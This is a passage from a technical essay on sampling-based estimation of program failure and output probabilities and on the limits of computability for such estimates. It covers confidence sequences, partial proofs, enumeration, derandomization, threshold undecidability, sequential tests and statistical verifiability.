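This freedom makes the interval wider. After 18,445 runs at 95 percent confidence, the interval extends 0.025 to each side of the average instead of 0.01, and reaching 0.01 takes about 139,000 runs. Better sequences use the fact that the average changes little from one run to the next. With such sequences and other improvements, Kueffner and colleagues needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool.

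Stopping early is more tempting when the error is relative, because the allowed error depends on the unknown value μ. For a relative error of at most 10 percent, the estimate must lie within 0.1 · μ of μ. Wu and Kawai (2025) warn in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* that a rule for stopping early may stop too soon if the first outcomes happen to have a high average and little spread.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

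When failures are rare, most runs of a program provide little information. Ray and Thakkar's (2026) tool DiSE avoids many of these runs by proving what happens on some inputs and sampling only from the others. Their paper, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, considers ordinary programs with random inputs and illustrates the method with a small safety monitor.

The monitor reads a positive whole number x, which equals k with probability 0.1 · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. It reports that all is well if x is below 50. Otherwise it may fail, depending on a condition too complicated for an automatic solver. The probability that x is at least 50 is 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0057, so only about one draw in 175 (the paper has 176) can give any information about the fault.

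DiSE first runs the monitor on a small sample of inputs. Almost all of them are below 50 and take the same branch. It then uses a solver to prove that *every* input below 50 takes this branch, and that the branch never fails. These inputs have a total probability of 0.9943, so the failure rate must lie between 0 and 0.0057. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, DiSE can stop without further sampling.

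For an error of 0.001, DiSE draws further samples only from inputs of at least 50. These make up 0.0057 of the total, so DiSE only needs to estimate their failure rate to within about 0.175. By the general formula, this takes about 60 runs, though DiSE needs somewhat more because it uses confidence sequences. Without the proof, the formula requires 1.8 million runs, and even a method that takes advantage of low failure rates may need about 22,000.

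In general, DiSE divides the inputs into regions, and its error bound has two parts:

- The sampled part adds up, over all sampled regions, the region's probability times the half-width of the interval for its failure rate.
- The unresolved part is the total probability of the regions that DiSE has neither sampled nor settled by proof.

Ray and Thakkar prove that the true failure rate lies within the sum of these two parts with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the tool stops. Ordinary sampling is the special case with a single region and no proofs.

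A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when the requirement is strict. Showing by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3 billion failure-free runs. If a proof rules out failure on all inputs except a region with probability one in a million, 3,000 failure-free runs on inputs from that region are enough.

Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 programs from a software verification competition, with a budget of 2,000 samples for each.

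| Method | Median half-width of the interval | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Proof only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE gave a narrower interval than proof alone on 50 programs, tied on 71 and gave a wider one on 5. Compared with sampling alone, its interval was narrower on 64 programs and wider on 62. But the sampling method used Wilson intervals, which Budde and colleagues class as unsound, so its intervals carry a weaker guarantee. In separate tests with rare failures, DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than sampling. Sampling was more efficient once the event's probability rose above about 1 percent.

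Two choices limit what the competition results can show. The programs came without an input distribution, so Ray and Thakkar supplied one that favours small numbers, which helps a tool that can settle a few likely regions by proof. They also dropped 147 of the original 601 programs, which exceeded the time limit because their loops didn't finish.

### The conditions

The guarantee depends on six conditions, counting those on how the tester stops and what error is acceptable.

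1. **The runs are independent draws from the distribution of interest.** Suppose a faulty random number generator makes every result appear ten times. Then 18,445 runs contain only about 1,845 separate results, and the error at 95 percent confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.032. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns of a similar problem in tests of language models, whose questions are often closely related. The distribution must also be the right one. DiSE's guarantee assumes that the tester knows exactly how likely each input is.

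2. **Every run ends.** It is enough that runs end with probability one, but the wait can be long. If we start the fair random walk at 10 and make 18,445 runs, about 150 of them will still be going after a million steps. Christensen and colleagues therefore require a finite expected running time.

3. **An algorithm can read the outcome off a finished run.** Consider a program that picks an ordinary program at random and prints its text. Every run ends, but sampling can't tell us how often the printed program halts, because no algorithm can determine this from the text.

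4. **The outcome lies in a known interval.** The formula uses the interval's length, so it gives no number of runs for the lottery from the second section, whose prizes have no upper limit.

5. **The tester fixes the number of runs in advance or uses a confidence sequence.**

6. **An error of ε and a probability δ of a worse error are acceptable.** Both can be as small as we like, but neither can be zero. An estimate of 0.500 with an error of 0.001 doesn't settle whether the true probability is above or below 1/2.

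## Is it randomness that makes estimation computable?

Unlike an exact calculation, a sampler allows some error and makes random draws. Allowing error is what makes the expected value computable. Given a program's code, a deterministic algorithm can estimate the same expected values, with an error bound that is certain to hold.

### Following every coin sequence

Suppose a program stops with probability one and its output lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm follows every possible coin sequence for 1, 2, 3, … steps and stops once the finished runs have a total probability above 1 − ε. It then reports S, the sum of each finished run's probability times its output.

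As with the bounded outputs in the second section, the unfinished runs can add only a little, here less than ε, so the expected value lies between S and S + ε. The algorithm always stops, and it needs no advance bound on its running time.

The parity program outputs 1 if the number of tosses is odd. With ε = 0.001, the algorithm stops after ten tosses, because the only unfinished sequence is then ten tails, which has probability 1/1,024. The runs with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 tosses have a total probability of 341/512. The probability of an odd number therefore lies between 0.66602 and 0.66699.

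By the general formula, sampling needs about 7.7 million runs for an interval this narrow, and that interval has only 95 percent confidence. Ten more tosses make the guaranteed interval 1,024 times narrower. Sampling would need about 8 trillion runs to match that, roughly a million times as many.

Like sampling, enumeration needs runs that end and readable outcomes in a known interval, so neither method works for the lottery with unlimited prizes. But enumeration draws no samples, so it needs neither independence nor δ.

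### What a machine with coins can list

In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, asked whether a machine with a random device can list any set that an ordinary machine cannot. A machine lists a set if it prints all the set's members, in any order, and nothing else, though it may run forever. Ordinary machines can list exactly the semi-decidable sets.

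With coins, "listing a set S" could mean two things:

- The machine prints exactly the set S with some positive probability, however small.
- S contains exactly those symbols that the machine prints with probability above 1/2.

De Leeuw and colleagues proved that under either definition, machines with fair coins can list only sets that ordinary machines can list.

Suppose S contains exactly the symbols that the machine prints with probability above 1/2. An ordinary machine can list S by following all the coin sequences for more and more steps. For each symbol, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that have printed it and lists the symbol once the sum exceeds 1/2.

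Now suppose the machine prints exactly S with probability only one in a million. By Lévy's zero–one law, in almost every run that prints exactly S, the chance of doing so, given the tosses so far, tends to 1 as the run continues. Some finite opening sequence of tosses therefore raises this chance above 1/2. If we build that sequence into the machine, it prints every member of S with probability above 1/2 and every other symbol with probability below 1/2. An ordinary machine can then list S as before.

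In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, Phillips describes one of the 1956 paper's examples, a machine that counts the tails before the first heads and, if there are r, prints the values of the r-th function in a computable family. With a fair coin, it prints function 5's values with probability 1/64. Fixing the first six flips as five tails followed by heads turns the machine into an ordinary program for that function.

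The theorem covers only sets that a machine lists with positive probability. Phillips objects that it must be wrong, because an endless sequence of fair coin tosses is uncomputable with probability one. A machine that copies out its tosses does print an uncomputable sequence with probability one. But it prints each particular sequence with probability zero, so nobody could use it to list a set chosen in advance, and it doesn't contradict the theorem.

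### Coin-tossing checkers and Rice's theorem

Enumeration also shows that a checker cannot get around Rice's theorem by tossing coins. Suppose a coin-tossing checker decides whether programs have some property, and for every program it answers correctly with probability at least 2/3. We can turn it into a checker that tosses no coins by enumerating the possible coin tosses.

Given a program, the ordinary checker simulates the coin-tossing checker on every possible sequence of coin tosses, for 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on. It tracks the total probability of the runs that have answered "yes" and the total probability of those that have answered "no". When one total exceeds 1/2, it stops and gives the corresponding answer.

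The right answer's total approaches a limit of at least 2/3, so it eventually exceeds 1/2, while the wrong answer's total never exceeds 1/3. The ordinary checker therefore always stops and is always right. Rice's theorem rules out such a checker for any non-trivial property of the output distribution, such as stopping with probability one, so the coin-tossing checker cannot exist either.

Farhat and Didehvar (2026) note in *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* that any probability above 1/2 is enough for this argument. The margin above 1/2 can differ from program to program. The probability must be a share of all runs, including any that never end, because discarding those runs changes the result, as a later section explains.

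Running the checker many times and taking a majority vote doesn't help, since that procedure is itself a coin-tossing checker. Sampling doesn't contradict the result because it returns an estimate rather than deciding a property of this kind.

### A coin that carries information

An ordinary algorithm can add up the probabilities of coin sequences only if it can calculate them. With fair coins, every sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. The algorithm can also calculate the probabilities for a biased coin if the bias is a computable number. But de Leeuw and colleagues proved that, for every uncomputable bias, a machine with such a coin can list some set that no ordinary machine can.

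Suppose a coin lands heads with probability h, the uncomputable termination probability from the first section. Knowing h to within 1/2ⁿ⁺³ is enough to decide whether program n halts, and we can estimate h that closely by tossing the coin and counting heads. For program 10, about 60 million tosses give the right answer with probability at least 2/3. A machine with this coin can therefore answer any halting question correctly with probability at least 2/3, which no machine with only fair coins can do.

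The extra power comes from the information in the bias. De Leeuw and colleagues showed that a machine whose coin has bias p can list exactly the sets that an ordinary machine can list when given the binary digits of p. With the digits of h, an ordinary machine could answer halting questions without tossing a coin.

Testers who sample inputs from real users also learn about a distribution that nobody has written down. An algorithm can't enumerate that distribution, so sampling has an advantage here, but the advantage comes from observing what users do.

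### What randomness buys

The benefit of coin flips is speed, but De Leeuw and colleagues cautioned that their results do not show how the speeds of machines with and without them compare.

A loop-free program with 100 coin tosses can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 · 10³⁰. Enumerating them at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Sampling takes 18,445 runs for an error of ε = 0.01 at 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), and this number depends only on ε and δ. With 14 tosses or fewer, enumeration needs fewer runs, at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and gives the exact answer.

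Computing an exact probability can take far fewer steps than the program has paths. Suppose a program tosses 100 coins and outputs 1 if more than 60 land heads. An algorithm only has to track the number of heads so far, so it can find the exact probability, about 0.018, with roughly 5,000 additions.

Nobody knows a shortcut for computing the exact probability of an output that works for every loop-free program. For example, a program might toss a coin for each of the 100 variables in a logical formula and output 1 if the resulting values make the formula true. The probability of a 1 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so finding it exactly means counting those assignments. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial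 time.

*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, recounts two results about this class. Leslie Valiant proved that computing the permanent of a table is #P-hard even when every entry is zero or one. If the ones mark which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Seinosuke Toda proved that an algorithm for such counting problems would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a counterpart of the arithmetical hierarchy whose quantifiers range only over strings of polynomial length.

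Whether these problems have a polynomial-time algorithm is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The proof doesn't cover general algorithms, which can also work with the individual bits of the numbers.

Exact counting turned out to be somewhat faster than researchers had expected. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to find a satisfying assignment grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm behind the refutation also counts the satisfying assignments. For formulas made of clauses of bounded length, it takes time 2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. This exponent grows only slightly more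 slowly than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the algorithm is consistent with an older conjecture, which rules out an exponent of n⁰·⁹⁹ or any other power of n below 1.

### Telling zero from tiny

Sampling takes little computation when ε is an absolute error. Suppose the formula with 100 variables has either no satisfying assignment or exactly one, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1/2¹⁰⁰. An estimate of 0 is within 0.01 of the true probability in both cases.

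A relative error of at most 50 percent is a much stricter requirement. The estimate must be 0 if the probability is 0, and positive if the probability is 1/2¹⁰⁰. In the second case, a sampler would need about 2¹⁰⁰ runs on average to get a single 1.

Cleverer algorithms face the same difficulty, because any algorithm that guarantees a small relative error can be used to decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. That problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

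For some counting problems, it is easy to distinguish a count of zero from a small positive one. For example, a fast algorithm can determine whether workers and jobs have a complete pairing. Counting these pairings exactly is #P-hard, but Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2004 that a randomized algorithm can estimate their number with a small relative error in polynomial time.

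### Removing the coins at little cost

Enumeration removes the randomness from an algorithm but can make it exponentially slower. Most computer scientists conjecture that randomness can be removed with only a polynomial slowdown, which would mean that P = BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time without randomness. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) defines BPP as the class that coin-tossing algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a probability of at least 2/3 of being right on every instance.

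Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that the conjecture follows from another conjecture, that some problem solvable in time 2 to the power O(n) requires logical circuits of exponential size. If so, an algorithm can use this hard problem to stretch a short random string into a long one that no small circuit can distinguish from real coin tosses. The short string needs only about log n bits, so there are polynomially many such strings. A deterministic algorithm can try them all and average the results to get an estimate with a small absolute error, as sampling does. For the loop-free program with 100 tosses, this would replace the 2¹⁰⁰ paths with a manageable list.

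A weaker list, called a hitting set, would also be enough to prove P = BPP. For every small circuit with a reasonable chance of success, it includes at least one coin sequence on which the circuit succeeds. This shows only that successes exist, not how common they are. *Hitting Sets Give Two-Sided Derandomization of Small Space* (2022) gives a short proof that one can still use a hitting set to build a deterministic algorithm for every problem in BPP.

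*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P = BPP because they find the circuit lower bound far more plausible than the alternative. Known proofs fall far short of that bound. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest bound proved for a problem in P is about 3.5n gates. Even for a much larger class of exponential-time problems, the strongest proved bound grows only in proportion to n · √(log n).

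The same paper describes a problem for which randomness still seems to help enormously, which is deciding whether two arithmetic circuits compute the same polynomial. A randomized algorithm evaluates both circuits at a random point from a large enough set. If the polynomials differ, the two values are unlikely to agree, so a few evaluations give the answer with high confidence. The best known deterministic algorithms for general circuits take exponential time. A proof of the conjecture that P = BPP would give a polynomial-time one, so the conjecture was still open in November 2026.

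In 2026 researchers removed the randomness from several narrower kinds of algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a fast parallel algorithm that finds complete pairings, such as those of workers and jobs, without randomness. Whether one existed had been an open question since the 1980s. In October OpenAI proved that randomness reduces memory use by at most a constant factor for algorithms whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (listed in Fortnow (2026), *Open No More*). In November Khanna, Putterman and Song published a linear-time algorithm, also without randomness, for finding the network with the smallest total weight that connects a set of points. As Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, earlier linear-time algorithms needed randomness, and AI generated the main ideas of the new one. All these problems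 already had polynomial-time algorithms without randomness, so the results don't settle whether P = BPP.

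## Can sampling tell whether a probability exceeds an exact threshold?

No method can always tell whether a probability exceeds an exact threshold, however many runs it makes. The following program ends with probability one and outputs a single bit, so it is easy to estimate the probability that it outputs 1. But deciding whether that probability exceeds 1/2 is as hard as the halting problem. Q is again any ordinary program, and x is its input.

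```
k := 1;
more := 1;
while (more = 1) { {more := 0} [1/2] {k := k + 1} };
run Q on x for at most k steps;
if (Q halted after exactly k steps) { v := 1 }
else { {v := 1} [1/2] {v := 0} }
```

The loop draws each number k with probability 1/2ᵏ. Suppose Q halts on x after t steps. The program outputs 1 if it draws k = t, which happens with probability 1/2ᵗ, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. It therefore outputs 1 with probability p = 1/2 + 1/2ᵗ⁺¹. If Q never halts on x, every run ends in the fair toss and p is 1/2. So p exceeds 1/2 exactly when Q halts on x.

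If t = 20, the excess is 1/2²¹, about one in two million. To tell this p from 1/2, an estimate must be accurate to within half the excess, which by the general formula takes about 3 × 10¹³ runs at 95 percent confidence. Each further step that Q takes before halting quadruples the number of runs needed. Running Q directly for 20 steps would give the answer.

Approximating p is easy even without sampling. If Q hasn't halted after m steps, p lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/2ᵐ⁺², so one algorithm can compute p to any accuracy for every Q and x. The undecidability comes entirely from asking whether p exceeds an exact threshold. A checker that tosses coins can't decide this either, because enumerating the possible coin tosses would turn it into an ordinary checker.

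### Equality of computable numbers

The same difficulty arises for computable real numbers in general. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace it to Émile Borel, who observed around 1912 that computing two unequal numbers precisely enough will show that they differ, but that we don't know in advance how much precision we need. Alan Turing encountered the same difficulty when computing the digits of a number. If a program's approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …, we can't yet write down the first binary digit, because a later approximation may fall just above or just below 1/2. In a 1937 correction to his paper on computable numbers, Turing therefore switched to a representation with overlapping intervals.

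Rice (1954) proved in *Recursive real numbers* that no algorithm can decide whether two computable numbers are equal. The threshold program gives a short proof, since an algorithm that could tell whether p equals 1/2 would solve the halting problem. If we know that two numbers differ, an algorithm can decide which is larger by computing both with increasing accuracy until their error intervals no longer overlap.

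Accepting either answer when p is exactly 1/2 doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm D always stops and correctly reports either "p ≥ 1/2" or "p ≤ 1/2". We change the threshold program so that when Q halts after exactly k steps, the program outputs Q's result, 0 or 1. Then p is above 1/2 if Q's result is 1 and below 1/2 if it is 0.

Let G be a program that takes the text of a program Q, builds the changed threshold program for Q running on its own text, and applies D to the result. G returns 0 if D reports "p ≥ 1/2" and 1 if D reports "p ≤ 1/2". When G runs on its own text, p is less than 1/2 in the first case and greater than 1/2 in the second. D's report is false in both cases, so D cannot exist. An algorithm that found a first binary digit for every p would be such a D, so Turing's difficulty with digits has no general solution.

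### The five comparisons when every run ends

Suppose a program stops with probability one and outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let Sₙ be the probability that it outputs 1 within n steps, and rₙ the probability that it is still running after n steps. Then p lies between Sₙ and Sₙ + rₙ, and rₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. An algorithm can therefore confirm p > q by finding an n with Sₙ > q, and p < q by finding an n with Sₙ + rₙ < q. It can refute p ≥ q, p ≤ q and p = q whenever they are false, but it can't always confirm them when they are true. Each question in the table is complete for its level.

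| Question | Every run ends with a bit | Arbitrary programs |
|---|---|---|
| Is p greater than q? | Σ1 | Σ1 |
| Is p less than q? | Σ1 | Σ2 |
| Is p at least q? | Π1 | Π2 |
| Is p at most q? | Π1 | Π1 |
| Is p equal to q? | Π1 | Π2 |

The threshold program shows that "greater than" is hard to decide, and swapping its outputs shows the same for "less than". "At most" is the negation of "greater than", and "at least" is the negation of "less than", so they are just as hard. "Equal to" is also hard because p is 1/2 exactly when Q runs forever.

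If outputs are also bounded, knowing that every run ends lowers three of the questions by one level, but questions at the first level remain undecidable. No algorithm can provide this knowledge for every program, because deciding whether a program stops with probability one is itself Π2-complete.

### A band around the threshold

The question becomes decidable if we accept either answer when p is less than a chosen half-width w > 0 away from q. In this gap version, the answer must be "above" if p is at least q + w, and "below" if p is at most q − w.

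The enumeration algorithm from the previous section always stops, and it can determine whether p is above or below q when the two differ by at least w. Once the total probability of the unfinished runs is below w, the algorithm answers "above" if Sₙ > q and "below" otherwise. If p ≥ q + w, then Sₙ > p − w ≥ q, so the answer is "above". If p ≤ q − w, then Sₙ ≤ p < q, so the answer is "below".

For the threshold program with q = 1/2 and w = 0.01, the answer must be "above" only if 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ is at least 0.01, meaning Q halts within five steps. If Q halts later or never, both answers count as correct. The gap version is decidable because answering it no longer requires deciding whether Q ever halts.

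The gap version also falls outside Rice's theorem, because its answer need not depend only on the output distribution. Any algorithm for it must sometimes give different answers to two programs with the same p. Suppose instead that some algorithm always gave such programs the same answer. It answers "below" at q − w and "above" at q + w, so by repeatedly halving the interval between them we can find a computable number c with points arbitrarily close to it that get the opposite answer from c. We can then write a program whose probability of outputting 1 is c if Q never halts and one of those nearby points if Q halts, with the point closer to c the longer Q takes. Such a program exists because this probability can be computed to any accuracy. The algorithm's answer for it would reveal whether Q halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

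### Wald's sequential test

Researchers in statistical model checking call the band an indifference region. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, use one to check requirements such as "a run succeeds with probability at least q". The user supplies the half-width w and two error probabilities: α for rejecting a program with p ≥ q + w, and β for accepting one with p ≤ q − w.

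They use a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each run, it computes how likely the results so far would be if p were q − w, divided by how likely they would be if p were q + w. It reports "below" once this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, reports "above" once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise makes another run. (The paper prints the two conclusions the wrong way round.)

With q = 1/2, w = 0.01 and α = β = 0.01, each 1 multiplies the ratio by 49/51 and each 0 multiplies it by 51/49, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The limits are 99 and 1/99, and the ratio passes one of them when either result leads by 115. The difference is therefore a random walk that starts at 0 and stops at 115 or −115. At p = 0.51, it stops at the wrong end with probability 0.00995, just within the permitted 1 percent.

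| True probability p | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13,225 |
| 0.51 | about 5,600 |
| 0.60 | 575 |
| 0.90 | 144 |

A majority vote over a fixed number of runs needs about 13,500 runs for the same error probabilities, whatever p is. The sequential test saves the most runs when p is far from the threshold. The number of runs it may need has no upper bound, though Younes and Simmons mention that one can stop it at a set maximum.

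Halving the band raises the required lead to 230. At p = 1/2, the test then takes 52,900 runs on average, four times as many as before. With a band from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2²¹, the test can detect a Q that halts after 20 steps, but it takes about 10 trillion runs on average.

Younes and Simmons also state the guarantee in reverse, as a limit on the probability that a rejected program is good. The test doesn't provide that limit, for the same reason that passing a ProbTest check doesn't show how likely a program is to meet its requirement.

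Requirements can contain other requirements. For example, a run might count as a success only if it reaches a state from which failure has probability below 1 percent. Each outer run then needs its own inner test, so the numbers of runs multiply. Errors in the inner tests also make the outer results less reliable. With q = 1/2 and w = 0.01, if the inner tests can err in either direction with probability 2 percent, a good program and a bad one may produce the same share of apparent successes, and more outer runs won't distinguish them.

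### Choosing the band

The choice of w depends on which mistakes the user can accept, not on the program or the test. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 0.001. With a band from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the test may pass a program whose failure rate is slightly above 0.001. A band from 0.0008 to 0.001 prevents this, apart from the 1 percent error, but the test may then reject programs that meet the requirement. If the failure rate is at either edge of this second band, the test takes about 200,000 runs on average.

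For many purposes, a failure rate of 0.00101 is no worse than one of 0.00099, so nothing useful is lost by allowing a band around the threshold. Small differences do matter in the threshold program, because whether p exceeds 1/2 depends on whether Q halts. To choose a band narrow enough to show whether Q halts, the user would need an upper bound on Q's halting time, which no algorithm can supply for every Q. Nor can an algorithm always tell whether p lies inside the band, because that also requires comparing p with exact numbers, the band's two edges.

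### What unlimited data can confirm

Suppose we can't see a program's code but can run it as often as we like. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a hypothesis verifiable if for every α > 0 there is a test with two properties. If the hypothesis is false, the test wrongly confirms it with probability at most α. If it is true, then with probability one the test confirms it from some point on.

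They prove that, under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of probability distributions. For a program that outputs a bit, a hypothesis is a set of possible values of p. The set is open if every value in it is surrounded by a small interval that also lies in the set, ignoring values outside 0 to 1. "p > 1/2" and "p ≠ 1/2" are therefore verifiable, but "p ≥ 1/2" and "p = 1/2" are not.

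The test for "p > 1/2" confirms the hypothesis after n runs if the share of ones is at least 1/2 + cₙ, where

cₙ = √(ln(π²n²/(6α)) / (2n)).

This margin is a one-sided version of the confidence sequence described earlier, so if p is at most 1/2, the probability that the test ever confirms the hypothesis is at most α. If p is above 1/2, the share of ones approaches p while cₙ shrinks to zero, so the test eventually confirms the hypothesis and keeps confirming it. For the threshold program with t = 20 and α = 0.05, cₙ falls to the amount by which p exceeds 1/2 after about 150 trillion runs.

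No test can verify "p ≥ 1/2". Such a test would have to confirm the hypothesis at p = 1/2, so after some number n of runs it would do so with probability above 0.9. For a fixed n, this probability is a polynomial in p, so it barely changes if p is slightly below 1/2. The hypothesis is then false, but the test would still confirm it with a probability far above α. This argument holds however the test computes its answer, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

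Verifiability resembles semi-decidability. Genin and Kelly illustrate this with a running program, since an observer can verify that it halts but not that it never will. However, neither notion implies the other. If a program only tosses a fair coin, we can prove immediately from its code that p = 1/2, but no number of runs can verify this.

Conversely, a hypothesis may be verifiable even though no algorithm can carry out a test for it. One example is "p > h", where h is the uncomputable termination probability from the first section. The set of p above h is open, so a test exists. If an algorithm could perform the test, we could apply it to coins whose bias is a known fraction, calculate when its chance of confirming exceeds α, and so list every fraction above h. This would make h computable, so no algorithm can perform the test.

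### Answers that are right in the end

A weaker requirement is that a method decide a question *in the limit*. This means it may change its answer finitely many times but is right from some point on. It need not indicate when it has reached that point.

If we treat "not confirmed" as "no", the test for "p > 1/2" gives only finitely many wrong answers with probability one, whatever p is, so it decides the question in the limit. Applied to the threshold program, it decides in the limit whether Q halts. An ordinary algorithm can do the same while changing its answer at most once, by answering "no" until Q halts and "yes" afterwards. By Shoenfield's limit lemma, the problems that algorithms can decide in the limit are exactly those in both Σ2 and Π2, a class called Δ2.

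Thomas Cover showed in 1973 that data can even determine, in the limit, whether an unknown average is rational, with some exceptions. Leshem (2026) explains the method in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. It starts with a list of all rational numbers in some order. At the j-th decision, after j⁵ runs for example, it draws an interval around the sample average, with a half-width slightly larger than the average's long-run deviations. It then finds the first listed number inside the interval. If that number is among the first j on the list, the method gives it as the answer. Otherwise it answers "irrational".

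For the parity program, the average is 2/3. If the list begins 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, the shrinking interval eventually excludes the first four fractions but still contains 2/3, so the answer settles on 2/3.

If the average is irrational, the interval always contains a fraction, but usually one far down the list. The numbers too close to one of the first j fractions have a total length of at most roughly 1/j¹·⁵, up to a slowly growing factor. The sum of these lengths over all j is finite, so almost every number lies in only finitely many of these regions. The exceptions, whose total length is zero, are irrational numbers with unusually close fractions unusually early in the list.

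Some exceptions are unavoidable. Amir Dembo and Yuval Peres proved in 1994 that a test can distinguish two hypotheses in the limit if each is a countable union of closed sets. The set of rational numbers meets this condition, since each single point is closed, but the set of irrational numbers does not.

The converse of their theorem needs an extra condition. If a measuring device returned the same number on every run with infinitely many exact digits, one look would settle whether it was a fraction. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, show that the converse holds for every pair of hypotheses once tests must work with measurements of finite precision. They compare several pairs of hypotheses about a coin's bias p:

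| Hypotheses | What a test can guarantee |
|---|---|
| p < 1/2 − w or p > 1/2 + w | Both errors small after a number of runs fixed in advance |
| p < 1/2 or p > 1/2 | Both errors small if the test may suspend judgement, for an unknown time |
| p ≤ 1/2 or p > 1/2 | A small chance of wrongly answering "above", and the right answer in the limit |
| p is a fraction, or a fraction plus √2 | Only the right answer in the limit |
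| p is a fraction or irrational | Not even that for every p |

The first three rows correspond, in order, to the gap version, the comparison of computable numbers known to differ, and a semi-decidable question. In the fourth row, every interval contains values of both kinds, so no finite number of runs gives evidence with a known error probability. A test can still be right in the limit by listing candidates of both kinds and repeatedly choosing the earliest one that fits the results so far.

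Cover's exceptions have total length zero, but a program can produce at least one of them. Given a program Q, we can simulate it on input 0 until it halts, then on input 1, and so on. Let p have a 1 in binary place n² whenever Q halts on another input in round n of the simulation, and 0 in every other place. If Q runs forever on some input, p has finitely many 1s and is rational. If Q halts on every input, p has infinitely many 1s with ever larger gaps between them, so its digits never settle into a repeating pattern and p is irrational.

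A program can output 1 with probability exactly p by tossing coins for the digits of a random number and stopping at the first digit that differs from p's. Deciding whether p is a fraction is therefore Σ2-complete, even though every such program stops after two tosses on average. If an algorithmic test were right in the limit for all these programs, another algorithm could calculate the probability that the test outputs "fraction" after n runs and report whichever answer was more likely. That would decide a Σ2-complete problem in the limit, which is impossible.

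Leshem characterizes which sets of fractions such tests can recognize when the average is known to be a fraction. Once the fractions are numbered, an algorithm can decide in the limit from the data whether the average belongs to a given set if and only if the set of its members' numbers is in Δ2. If it is, Cover's method finds the average's number, and a second procedure decides in the limit whether that number belongs. Conversely, a test that works for all data must work when every observation equals the same fraction. Generating that constant sequence requires no randomness, so running the test on it gives an ordinary algorithm that decides membership in the limit.

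Random data thus do not expand what algorithms can decide in the limit about a known fraction. Almost-sure termination cannot be decided even in the limit, because it is Π2-complete and so lies outside Δ2.

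## What happens when some runs never end or are discarded?

If every run ends, an algorithm can estimate a probability to any accuracy, even when it can't compare that probability with an exact threshold. If some runs may never end, no algorithm can estimate every program's termination probability to within 0.49. Always reporting 1/2, whatever the program, guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee a noticeably smaller one.

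To prove this, we can treat running any ordinary program Q on an input x as a probabilistic program that never flips a coin. It stops with probability 1 if Q halts on x and 0 otherwise. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability is at least 0.51 if Q halts and at most 0.49 if it doesn't, so rounding the estimate to the nearest whole number would solve the halting problem.

A randomized estimator can't do this either. If its estimate were within 0.49 of the true value with probability at least 2/3 for every program, rounding the estimate would give a randomized algorithm that decides the halting problem. Enumerating that algorithm's possible coin tosses would then give a deterministic algorithm that decides it, which is impossible.

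For the same reason, the question is undecidable even with a very wide band around the threshold. An algorithm that only has to answer "above" when the termination probability is at least 0.99 and "below" when it is at most 0.01 would still have to distinguish programs that terminate with probability 1 from those that terminate with probability 0.

The same construction applies to ordinary programs with random inputs. A program that ignores its input and runs Q on x halts on every input or on none, so the share of inputs on which it halts is 1 or 0 under any input distribution. No algorithm can estimate this share to within 0.49 for every program.

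### What a timeout measures

Testers usually set a timeout that cuts off any run still going after T steps. Every run then ends, and we can record a 1 if the program stopped in time and a 0 if it didn't. By the general formula, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the probability of stopping *within T steps* with an error of at most 0.01 at 95 percent confidence.

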